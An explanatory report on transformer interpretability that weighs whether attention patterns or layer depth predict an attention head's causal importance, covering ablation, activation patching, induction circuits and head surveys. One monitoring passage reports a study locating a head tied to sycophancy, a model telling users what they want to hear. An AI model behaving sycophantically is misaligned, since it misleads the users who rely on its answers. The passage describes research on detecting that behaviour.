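# Whether an attention head's causal importance depends on its layer or on its attention pattern

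## What a head's layer, attention pattern and causal importance are

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from some tokens to others. A small transformer may have 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12, and large ones have thousands. To learn how a model arrives at an answer, researchers have to find the heads that matter for it. They often start with each head's attention pattern, the record of which tokens the head draws on. The pattern is easy to compute and inspect, but it may be a poor guide to how much the model relies on the head. The head's layer, the information it passes on and what later parts of the network do with that information could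 matter as much or more.

### Heads and the residual stream

This report uses the description of attention heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running sum for each token, which is its original vector plus everything the layers so far have added, is called the residual stream. A layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that processes each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

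A head works in three steps. It multiplies the stream vector at each token by a matrix $W_V$, which yields a shorter "value" vector. At each token it then takes a weighted average of the values at that token and the earlier ones. Finally it multiplies the average by a second matrix, $W_O$, which restores the full length of the stream. In one line, the head's output at token $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

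where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at token $j$ as the head's layer receives it, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that the head, at token $i$, gives to token $j$. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each $i$. The model learns $W_V$ and $W_O$ in training and keeps them fixed afterwards, whereas $A$ changes with every text. (The formula ignores bias terms and the rescaling that happens before each layer.)

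The shares come from two more learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The head computes a "query" $W_Q x_i$ and a "key" $W_K x_j$, takes their dot product as a score, and turns the scores for each $i$ into shares with the softmax function. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into two circuits. The QK circuit, made of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, made of $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head writes when it attends to them. A researcher can study the OV circuit separately by running the model once, saving all the attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen.

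The table below shows an attention pattern, with invented numbers, for the text "Mary laughed and Mary". The model places a start marker before the text. Each row is for the token where the head is working, and each column is for a token it takes information from.

| | start | Mary | laughed | and | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 1.00 | | | | |
| **Mary** | 0.95 | 0.05 | | | |
| **laughed** | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | | |
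| **and** | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |
| **Mary** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The upper right is empty because a token cannot attend to later ones. In the last row, the head puts 0.80 on "laughed", the word that came after "Mary" the first time. This is characteristic of an induction head, which attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The table doesn't show the OV circuit, so a head with exactly these numbers could either raise or lower the probability of "laughed" as the next word. It also doesn't show the size of the value vectors. Elhage and colleagues note that heads often attend to some default token when nothing in the text matches, and that the value vector there is small, so the 0.90s in the first column may contribute almost nothing to the head's output.

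### Layer position and token position

"Position" has two meanings in this literature. A head's layer position is the index of its layer, counted from the input and usually starting at zero, so L30H7 means head 7 in layer 30. A token's position is its place in the text. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish the two by specifying a head's output by layer, head and position, where "position" means the token's position.

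Whether a token matters and whether a head matters are separate questions, but findings about one are easily mistaken for findings about the other. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a transformer for a number-theory problem whose input positions are labelled with whole numbers. Position 31 had the largest causal effect on the output but received almost no attention, while position 11, one of the two that received the most attention, was not among the ten with the largest effect. This is a mismatch between attention and the importance of tokens, not heads. Much of the older dispute about attention was also about tokens. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention distributions could yield identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found only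 a weak correlation between a token's attention weight and gradient-based measures of its importance. Even if attention is an unreliable guide to which tokens matter, it could in principle still identify the important heads.

### Removing or replacing a head's output

The causal importance of a head is the change in a stated measure of the model's behaviour when a researcher removes or replaces the head's output:

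$$I(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, m(x) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h)) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ ranges over the inputs of a task, $m$ is the measure (higher is better), and $\mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h)$ means running the model on $x$ with the head's output replaced by $\tilde h$. The researcher chooses the task, the measure and the replacement, and a head's causal importance is defined only relative to those choices.

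Zero ablation sets $\tilde h$ to zeros. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) applies it to a model with 4 layers of 4 heads, at several stages of training. Before a transition in the model's learning, removing any single head raised the loss (prediction error, measured in nats) by less than 0.02. Midway through the transition, in one version of the task, removing L0H3 raised the loss by 1.41 nats, while removing a head in layer 1 raised it by at most a tenth as much. After the transition, removing any single head in layer 0 raised the loss by between 3.1 and 3.7 nats. Zeroing has a known weakness, which the paper acknowledges. It gives later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, so part of the increase in loss may come from the unusual inputs rather than the missing information.

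Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset, which keeps what the head adds on every input and removes only what varies. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) used it on video transformers with 384 heads each. In each of 3,000 trials, they ablated a random quarter of the heads and measured the drop in accuracy. They defined a head's importance as the average drop over the trials in which it was ablated. They ablated many heads at once because heads often duplicate each other's work, so ablating one alone changes little. But this average measures a head's importance when 95 others are also ablated, which may differ from its importance in an intact network.

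In resample ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a different input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", using replacement values from 15 other prompts. The later layers then receive values similar in kind to their usual input, but from a prompt about a different fact.

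In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". In the last run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one head's output copied in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that head carried information about which landmark the text named. Patching will have no effect on a head that handles only what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city, even if the model needs that head to answer correctly.

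The copying can also go the other way, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works. If the job needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A head's measured importance can therefore depend on the direction of the copy.

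Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter by having GPT-2 small complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". They corrupted the prompt either by swapping a name or by adding random noise to the name's vector. With the measure held fixed, the two methods picked out different sets of heads. Under noise, L0H10 seemed to harm the model, although earlier work had found that it helps. It did not seem harmful when names were swapped. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the head's normal behaviour, since a head in the first layer reads the noisy vectors directly. The choice of measure matters too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that accuracy cannot fall below a floor and moves coarsely near its ceiling, so it can hide real differences between heads. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which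 here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

### Direct and indirect effects

An ablation measures a head's total effect. McGrath and colleagues separate this into a direct effect, which reaches the output straight through the residual stream, and an indirect effect, which passes through later components. Changing the head's output while holding every other component at its original value isolates the direct effect. Because the stream is a sum, one can compute this effect by passing the change in the head's output through the model's final conversion to logits, with the rescaling factor held fixed.

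Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example of a purely indirect effect. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head in layer 0, which copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1, which responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Ablating the head stops the model from producing the answer, but the head has no direct effect, because only the neuron writes anything that favours "Prize". McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in whole layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, while ablating very late layers had only direct effects, because they have few later layers to act through.

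A component's direct and indirect effects can also partly cancel. In the middle layers of one model, later components made up for roughly 70% of the loss after an ablation, which is called self-repair. If a component contributes 1.0 to the logit of the right answer and later layers restore 0.7 after it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.3. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that the intact model was not using the component.

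### Three claims about what predicts importance

The evidence bears on three claims:

- **(a)** A head's attention pattern is enough to predict its causal importance.
- **(b)** A head's layer predicts its importance better than its pattern does.
- **(c)** Neither is enough, because importance also depends on what the head writes and on what later reads it.

People have seldom argued explicitly for claim (a). Kadem and Zheng describe it more as a habit in early work, where researchers found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to their referents and took these tidy patterns as explanations of behaviour.

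Claim (b) is appealing because of maps of head importance across a whole model. In TinyLlama, which has 22 layers of 32 heads, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) finds that the most important heads for school-level mathematics problems cluster in layers 8 to 16. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched each head of a language model individually and found that only a handful, all in middle layers, changed the answer much. Patching an equal number of random heads had almost no effect. However, most heads in those same middle layers must also have had little effect. Because the random set mixes heads from all depths, the comparison also cannot show whether the effect comes from the particular heads chosen or from their layers. Separating the two requires a layer-matched control, which is a comparison set with the same number of heads from each layer as the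 chosen set.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues provides evidence for claim (c). They switched off the MLP in one block (their word for a layer) and re-estimated the importance of that block's heads. Because the heads come before the MLP, their layer, patterns and outputs stayed the same, and only the downstream computation changed. Some heads still moved a long way in the ranking. Part of the movement could be noise, since the ranking is based on random trials, but it's hard to see how pattern and layer could account for the rest.

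A head's layer could predict its importance well without causing it. Training may tend to place heads that do a certain job at a certain depth, in which case the layer number is a marker for the job. The layer number does not appear in the formula for a head's output, so depth can act only through what earlier layers have written into $x_j$ and through the later components that read the result. Showing that depth does act requires moving a layer, or changing its surroundings, and observing the effect.

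Prediction is enough for someone who only wants a shortlist of heads to test. Testing every head individually takes one evaluation per head (704 for TinyLlama) and must be repeated for each new task, whereas a score based on patterns needs only ordinary runs of the model. Explaining or editing a model requires more than prediction, because editing a head that is merely located among the important ones may not change the behaviour. In pruning, where engineers delete heads to reduce computation, a bad score leads them to delete heads that the model needs.

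A wrong shortlist may be hardest to notice in monitoring. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and identifies L30H7 as the head most specific to it among those tested. None of six metrics, including the entropy and span of the head's attention and the size of its output, marked it as unusual. The researchers found it only when they ablated it.

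## What the transformer's structure implies about layer and pattern

Part of the answer follows from the transformer's equations. Replacing a head's output changes the model's behaviour by an amount that depends on how much the output changes and how sensitive the rest of the network is to that change. The attention pattern affects the output, while the layer affects both the output and the sensitivity.

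### The first-order effect of replacing a head's output

Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output $h_i$ at each token $i$ with some other vector $\tilde h_i$. Let $g_i = \partial m / \partial h_i$ be the gradient, a vector that gives the change in the measure $m$ for a small nudge to each coordinate of $h_i$. If $m$ responded to the head's output along a straight line, the loss from the replacement would be

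$$m(x) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = \tilde h)) \approx \sum_i g_i \cdot (h_i - \tilde h_i)$$

Averaging over inputs gives a first-order estimate of causal importance. Apart from the sign, this is the formula for attribution patching, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use in *AtP* to search large models with little compute.

For zero ablation, $\tilde h_i$ is zero, and substituting the expression for a head's output gives

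$$I(h) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\big(g_i^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j\big)\Big]$$

The head's attention pattern appears here as $A_{ij}$ and nowhere else. Each share of attention multiplies the number in brackets, which is how much the information at token $j$ helps the answer once the OV circuit has transformed it and the head has written it at token $i$. That number can be positive, zero or negative. (The separation isn't perfectly clean. The researcher computes $g_i$ on a normal run, in which the head's output has already influenced the later layers.)

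A head's layer affects its importance through $x_j$, which carries more results from earlier layers the deeper the head is, and through $g_i$, which summarises how later components respond. Because the stream is a sum, a small change to a head's output has the same effect as making that change to the stream just after the layer's heads have added their outputs. All heads in a layer therefore share the same $g_i$ as well as the same $x_j$, so to first order they can differ in importance only through their patterns and OV circuits. Layer-matched controls are informative because comparing heads within a layer holds $x_j$ and $g_i$ fixed.

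Part of $g_i$ comes from the direct path to the output. When the measure is the difference between two words' logits, this part points along the difference between the vectors the model uses to score those words. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by the dot product of their output with that difference. It does not equate these scores with the true effect of an intervention, because the final rescaling and the later components can respond nonlinearly.

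The rest of $g_i$ passes through later components, whose number depends on the layer. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, 132 later heads can read the output of a head in layer 0, but none can read the output of a head in layer 11. A last-layer head's output still passes through that layer's MLP and the conversion to logits, but both process each token separately. If the measure concerns only the next word after the final token, $g_i$ for a last-layer head is therefore zero at every other token, wherever the head attends.

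### How heads in different layers combine

A later head reads the stream through its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Changing the later head's queries or keys changes where it attends, and changing its values changes what it moves. The earlier head can do this only if the directions it writes in overlap with those the later head reads. A head's vectors typically have between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the stream, so two heads can easily use separate directions and never interact.

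The best-understood example of K-composition is the induction circuit, a pair of heads that continues repeated text. Take the text "Mary laughed and Mary" again, in a model with two layers:

1. In layer 0, a previous-token head (one that attends mainly to the token just before) works at "laughed" and attends to "Mary". It adds to the stream at "laughed" a vector meaning, roughly, "the previous token is Mary".
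2. In layer 1, the induction head computes a key at every token. The key at "laughed" now includes the information that "Mary" came before it.
3. At the second "Mary", the induction head computes a query from the current token. Its QK circuit gives a high score when the current token matches the previous-token information in a key, so the head attends to "laughed".
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies the identity of "laughed" and raises its logit as the next word.

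The key in step 2 has to include what the first head wrote in step 1, so the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head. Heads in the same layer all read the same stream, and the layer adds their outputs only after they have all finished. The circuit constrains only the order of the layers, so it could use layers 0 and 1 or layers 4 and 20. A one-layer model learned induction on synthetic repeating text when its two heads ran in sequence, so that the second could read the first's output, but not when they ran in parallel.

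In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "laughed" depends only on that word and its place in the text, so the score between "Mary" and "laughed" can't depend on the word just before "laughed". Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models without MLPs learn cruder rules, in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the probability of a third. As a side effect, a head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because its pattern and its output each involve only two of the three words.

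Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model can't do the same task by any method unless the product of its number of heads, the width of its stream and its bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers with one head each can do it at a fixed width, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length.

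Their proof uses a text with $k$ hidden bits and a marker just before the one that the model must retrieve at the end. In a one-layer model, the heads' attention scores for the bits can't depend on where the marker is. At the final token, each head reduces all the bits to a weighted average and a total weight. Those few numbers must therefore encode all $k$ bits, since the marker could be in front of any of them. The result holds no matter how powerful the processing after the attention layer is. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that induction heads don't occur in one-layer models.

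Trained models use this division of labour. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model without MLPs to label an image by finding the matching image among earlier examples. When they deleted the outputs of the first-layer heads but held the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors at their normal values, accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%. By the end of training, the first-layer heads contributed almost entirely through the second layer, although earlier in training they had also helped directly.

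The connections between heads were more complicated than the four steps suggest. The model had three previous-token heads, and each of them alone was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Because of a software bug, Elhage and colleagues originally reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model read from a single first-layer head. The corrected analysis showed that two of these induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

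### Three heads with the same pattern

Heads with the same attention pattern can differ in causal importance because they are in different layers. In an invented example, heads P, Q and R each put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token. An induction head in layer 5 is the last component that reads previous-token information, and the three heads' outputs have no direct effect on the logits. Any of the three can therefore affect the model's output only if it is before layer 5.

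| Head | Layer | Attention to previous token | What it writes | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 2 | 0.9 | The previous token's identity, which the induction head reads | 3.5 logits |
| **Q** | 8 | 0.9 | The same as P, but after the last reader | 0 |
| **R** | 2 | 0.9 | A vector in a direction that nothing reads | 0 |

Removing P cuts the induction head's attention on the right token from 0.8 to 0.1. If each unit of attention adds 5 to the right answer's logit, removing P lowers that logit by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Removing Q or R changes nothing.

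The three heads would have equal pattern scores. Their layers distinguish P from Q but not from R. In the formula, P and R share a gradient, but R's output is perpendicular to it. Q writes the same vector as P, but the gradient in layer 8 has no component in that direction because no later component reads it. P's importance also depends on the induction head. Deleting that head would make P as unimportant as the other two without changing P's layer, pattern or output.

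In real networks, directions overlap a little, so effects are rarely exactly zero, but something like the contrast between P and R does occur. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a multiplication task, heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 had equally concentrated attention, each with a normalised entropy of 0.22 (0 means all the attention goes to one place, and 1 means it is spread evenly). Ablating head 2 had a large effect, while ablating head 0 had almost none. Entropy doesn't measure where the attention goes, though, so the two heads may have been attending to different things. The comparison therefore shows that concentration alone isn't enough to identify an important head, but it leaves open whether the full attention pattern would be.

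### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The first-order formula can be very inaccurate when attention is close to 0 or 1. With all other scores fixed, a token's share of attention follows an S-shaped curve as its own score changes, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

In the example, the slope at 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the score must fall by about 3.6 to bring the share down to 0.1. A straight-line estimate predicts a drop in attention of 0.57 and a loss of 2.9 logits, close to the true loss of 3.5. If the induction head had started at 0.99, the true loss would be about 4.5 logits, but the straight-line estimate would be only 0.3. P would look unimportant because the attention of the head that relies on it was already so close to 1. Elhage and colleagues anticipated this problem for gradient-based methods applied to induction heads.

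Kramár and colleagues found this problem in a 12-billion-parameter model, where the formula gave low ranks to many queries and keys whose true effects were large. They removed many of these errors by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. Attention near zero causes a similar problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that a small attention share $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a share of 0.01. Until then, a head may appear to have no influence over where a later head attends.

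Cancellation is another source of error. Suppose a head's direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the total to 0.01, a tenth of its true value. Self-repair can produce the opposite mistake. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that a backup head may change its attention only when the earlier head's output has moved far enough. The gradient can then make the earlier head look important even though the model would fully compensate for its removal.

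One might expect these errors to depend mainly on the component under study. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found otherwise. Writing $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation, they split the error into

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure, and so describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. For individual MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the whole network's response with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two differed by a factor of between 2 and 66 and had almost no correlation (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature made it worse. So what comes after a component affects how reliable the estimate is, as well as how large it is. Zhang and Wang suggest comparing the size of the $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}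 H \delta$ term with the first-order estimate. When the two are about equal, even the sign of the estimate may be wrong.

The approximation is often good enough for single heads. When Nanda compared it with real activation patching in GPT-2 small, it worked well for head outputs and badly for whole residual-stream vectors. A head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so replacing it changes the stream less. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to which factors matter, even where its estimates are inaccurate.

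### Layer and pattern are not independent

In a trained model, a head's layer and pattern are linked, although the three-head example treats them as separate properties. The head computes its pattern from the residual stream, which earlier layers have changed. A head in layer 0 can base its pattern only on the tokens and their positions, while a deeper head can also use what earlier layers have computed.

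L4H11 in GPT-2 small, for example, has an exceptionally clean previous-token pattern that depends on attention in earlier layers. It gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as everything else combined. GPT-2 starts by adding a different position vector to the token at each place in the text, and L4H11 could use these vectors to find the previous token. But averaging them in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share the same one, leaves its pattern almost unchanged. When every fifth token cannot attend to the token before it in layers 0 to 3, L4H11 loses its clean pattern, even with the position vectors intact.

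The likely mechanism has several stages. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention roughly evenly over earlier tokens, which writes a new position signal into the residual stream. Heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 use that signal to favour recent tokens, while giving the current token a low score. The previous token therefore gets the most attention, but L3H3 gives it only about twice as much as all other tokens combined. L4H11 appears to combine the outputs of several such heads into a sharper pattern. Blurring the position signal just before L2H2 badly disrupts that head's pattern, but blurring it just before L4H11 has very little effect.

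L4H11's weights would presumably not produce this pattern in layer 0, where there would be nothing to gather. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, trace such dependence more generally. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest sets of earlier components and of directions in the stream without which the attention would not have occurred. In models including GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, a few directions consistently sufficed, and interfering with them changed the models' performance.

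This link makes it harder for any survey to separate the effect of layer from the effect of pattern. If a certain pattern can form only after certain layers, a correlation between importance and either layer or pattern will partly reflect the other.

L4H11 also seems to act as head P, though less decisively. On a prompt that leads it to repeat an earlier phrase, GPT-2 small predicts "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability. Redirecting L4H11's attention so that its output indicates that "ninja" comes before "pirate" instead, and doubling that output, changes the probabilities to 65% for "pirate" and 26% for "turtle", as one would expect if later induction heads read L4H11's output. Without the doubling, the probabilities hardly change. The later heads may also read from other previous-token heads, in which case the model doesn't depend on L4H11 alone, even though L4H11 has a much cleaner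 attention pattern than the others.

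## Surveys of all heads in a model: what predicts causal effect

Heads with the same attention pattern can differ in importance, but the transformer's equations do not show how often this happens in trained models. To find out, researchers score every head in a model, measure each head's causal effect, and check whether the scores correlate with the effects.

### From attention weights to pruned heads

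These surveys grew out of a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The dispute began with token studies by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith. According to Kadem and Zheng, Serrano and Smith found that removing a token with high attention often made little difference to the prediction, while removing one with low attention sometimes ruined it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation matches human intuition, as when a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative attends to emotional words. A faithful explanation correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the model. An attention pattern can be plausible without being faithful, or it can be only roughly faithful. Across 50 training runs of the number-theory transformer from the first section, 198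 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to composite ones. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* reports that seven of the ten positions with the largest causal effects in one of these models were prime. But attention gave little indication of which primes mattered most.

Michel and colleagues (2019) zeroed heads in BERT, an early language model with 144 of them, and found that most contributed very little. Voita and colleagues (2019) instead attached a learnable mask to each head and trained the model with a penalty that pushed it to rely on fewer heads. This procedure finds the heads a model needs after many others have been removed. They put their conclusion in the paper's subtitle: specialised heads "do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned".

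That conclusion gives some support to claim (a), because researchers recognise specialised heads largely by their attention patterns. But specialised heads may tend to sit in particular layers, in which case the layer could explain their importance just as well.

### Confounding by depth

Suppose a model has three heads in an early layer and three in a late one, with these invented pattern scores and causal effects:

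| Layer | Pattern score | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Early | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Early | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Late | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.28 |

Across all six heads, the correlation between score and effect is about 0.95. Within each layer it is −1, so heads with higher scores have smaller effects. The pooled correlation is positive only because the late layer has both higher scores and larger effects.

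Comparing a high-scoring head with randomly chosen heads doesn't control for layer. The head with a score of 0.9 has an effect of 0.28, well above the average of 0.155 for all six heads, so it would usually have a larger effect than a random head. But its effect is slightly smaller than the average of 0.295 for the other two heads in its layer. Layer differences can also hide a relationship between score and effect. If scores rise with depth while effects fall, the pooled correlation can be near zero even if scores and effects are strongly positively correlated within every layer.

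The link between pattern and depth seen in L4H11 also appears across whole models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small GPT-style architectures, most of them 50 times from different random starting weights. They matched each head in one copy with the head in another copy with the most similar attention pattern. Even when the match could come from any layer, it usually came from the same layer or a nearby one. A score based on attention patterns therefore probably carries some information about depth.

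A survey can still show how many heads matter and which scores are useful for shortlisting them. In the invented example, choosing heads by pattern score would find the three most important ones. But the pooled numbers cannot separate the effect of pattern from the effect of layer. Even a strong correlation within a layer could be due to the OV circuit, since training may give heads with similar patterns similar kinds of output.

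### What surveys find about layers

An important head's function does seem to be related to its depth. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied why a model that has learned an edited fact often fails to use it in a chain of reasoning. They tested GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 20 heads, on two-step questions, such as who is the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. The intermediate answer is Portugal, and the final answer is Portugal's president. The corrupted prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi, which changes the country to Argentina and the final answer to Javier Milei.

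Zhao and colleagues patched one head at a time, at every token, from the clean run into the corrupted one. They measured what fraction of the difference in logits each head recovered, averaged over 100 cases. They did this once for the intermediate step and once for the final answer. Only 54 of the 720 heads recovered at least 1% on either measure:

| Stronger effect on | Heads | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
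| Intermediate step (more than twice the other effect) | 14 | 23 |
| Final answer (more than twice the other effect) | 9 | 31 |
| Neither (a comparable effect on both) | 31 | not part of the test |

To check whether the eight-layer gap could be due to chance, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the labels of the 14 intermediate-step heads and the 9 final-answer heads many times. A gap at least that large appeared in 1.6% of the shuffles (p = 0.016). They call the result a shift in depth rather than a clean separation because the test used only 23 heads, and more than half of the 54 heads contributed to both steps.

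The experiment also doesn't establish that the earlier heads find "Portugal" while the model answers the longer question, because Zhao and colleagues measured the intermediate effect on a separate prompt that asked only for the country. Heads that help with the short question may have the same function in the long one, but that would need its own test.

More importantly for claim (b), the median layers describe only heads that had already passed the threshold, so they give little indication of which heads would pass it. Even if all 54 were in the last 13 layers, about four-fifths of the heads in those layers would still have fallen short. When Zhao and colleagues traced a single question in detail, they likewise found that only a few heads were active even in the busiest layers. Someone who knew only a head's layer could reasonably guess its role if it turned out to matter, but would usually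 be wrong to predict that it mattered.

Bali and colleagues come closer to testing how a head's pattern relates to its importance when the layer is held fixed. They matched each head to its closest counterpart in the same layer of every other copy of the model, and defined the head's stability as the average similarity between its attention pattern and those of its matches. A stability near 1 means that nearly every copy develops a head with that pattern. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last layer. Heads in the middle layers also had the patterns least like those of their neighbours.

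They then zeroed each head in one copy and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with stability. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth, meaning that in later layers, heads whose patterns recurred less consistently across copies tended to be somewhat more important than other heads in the same layer.

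This is weak evidence, because a correlation across eight heads must reach about 0.7 in absolute value to pass the usual test for statistical significance. Stability also measures how reproducible a pattern is, not what it looks like. If the trend holds up, though, researchers who look for important heads by searching for well-known patterns could miss some in later layers. Patterns become well known because they recur across models, and the patterns of some important later heads would not.

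The copies behaved similarly even though their middle-layer attention patterns differed, much as Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights can yield the same prediction. The copies' residual streams were more similar than their attention patterns, although Bali and colleagues had to use different similarity measures for the two.

In another analysis, Bali and colleagues mapped heads from many architectures, placing heads close together if their outputs varied in similar ways across prompts. Heads at the same relative depth clustered together, which led the researchers to a stronger conclusion, that relative depth determines a head's role more than the specific architecture does. That may be right, but the analysis compares depth with features such as the total number of layers, not with attention pattern, so it doesn't support claim (b).

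### Heads that attend to the answer

An attention head's pattern can look right for a task and still be a poor predictor of the head's causal importance. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models (3 to 72 billion parameters) sequences of seven symbols to continue. For instance, the right answer after AAABAAA is B. In an earlier study, people had done the same task while researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity (EEG).

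Pinier and colleagues mainly asked whether the heads that resemble the brain are the ones the model relies on. Their task had eight types of sequence, which makes 28 pairs. A head got a high "brain score" if its outputs differed most between the pairs whose EEG signals differed most. Within each model, they correlated the ranking of heads by brain score with the ranking by patching effect. The average correlation was 0.017, and the highest in any model was 0.077.

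Noise could explain some of this weakness, because there are only twenty-eight pairs and the ranking of the many heads with tiny effects is unreliable. In Llama-3.1-70B, effect sizes from a gradient-based estimate and from full patching correlated at 0.983, but the two methods' rankings of all the heads correlated at only 0.60. Noise on that scale would not reduce a strong relationship to 0.017, though, and ablations also suggested that the relationship is weak. Averaged over the models, removing heads in order of patching effect lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. Removing them in order of brain score lowered accuracy by at most 12.8 points more than random removal, and only after about twice as many heads had been removed.

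The brain score depends on a head's output, so this result alone gives no information about attention patterns. Pinier and colleagues then grouped the 20 most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B by where they attended. One group, the "novelty" heads, attended more to the symbol that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Another, the "repetition" heads, attended more to symbols that recurred. The researchers used each group's average attention profile as a template and scored every head in all 17 models by how closely its attention matched each template.

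When Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best matched the novelty template, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. Removing novelty heads also did less damage than a typical random removal on seven of eight further tasks. These heads had seemed likely to matter because the symbol that appears once is the correct answer in five of the eight sequence types, and because their attention followed human gaze in every model, with an average correlation of 0.37.

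The heads with the largest patching effects tended to attend to the same symbol in those five sequence types. So where a head attended did not show whether its causal effect was large or small. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, the novelty pattern is plausible but not faithful. Pinier and colleagues suggest that softmax may be part of the reason. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing later in the model depends on its output, so a head can have a clear pattern without a corresponding function.

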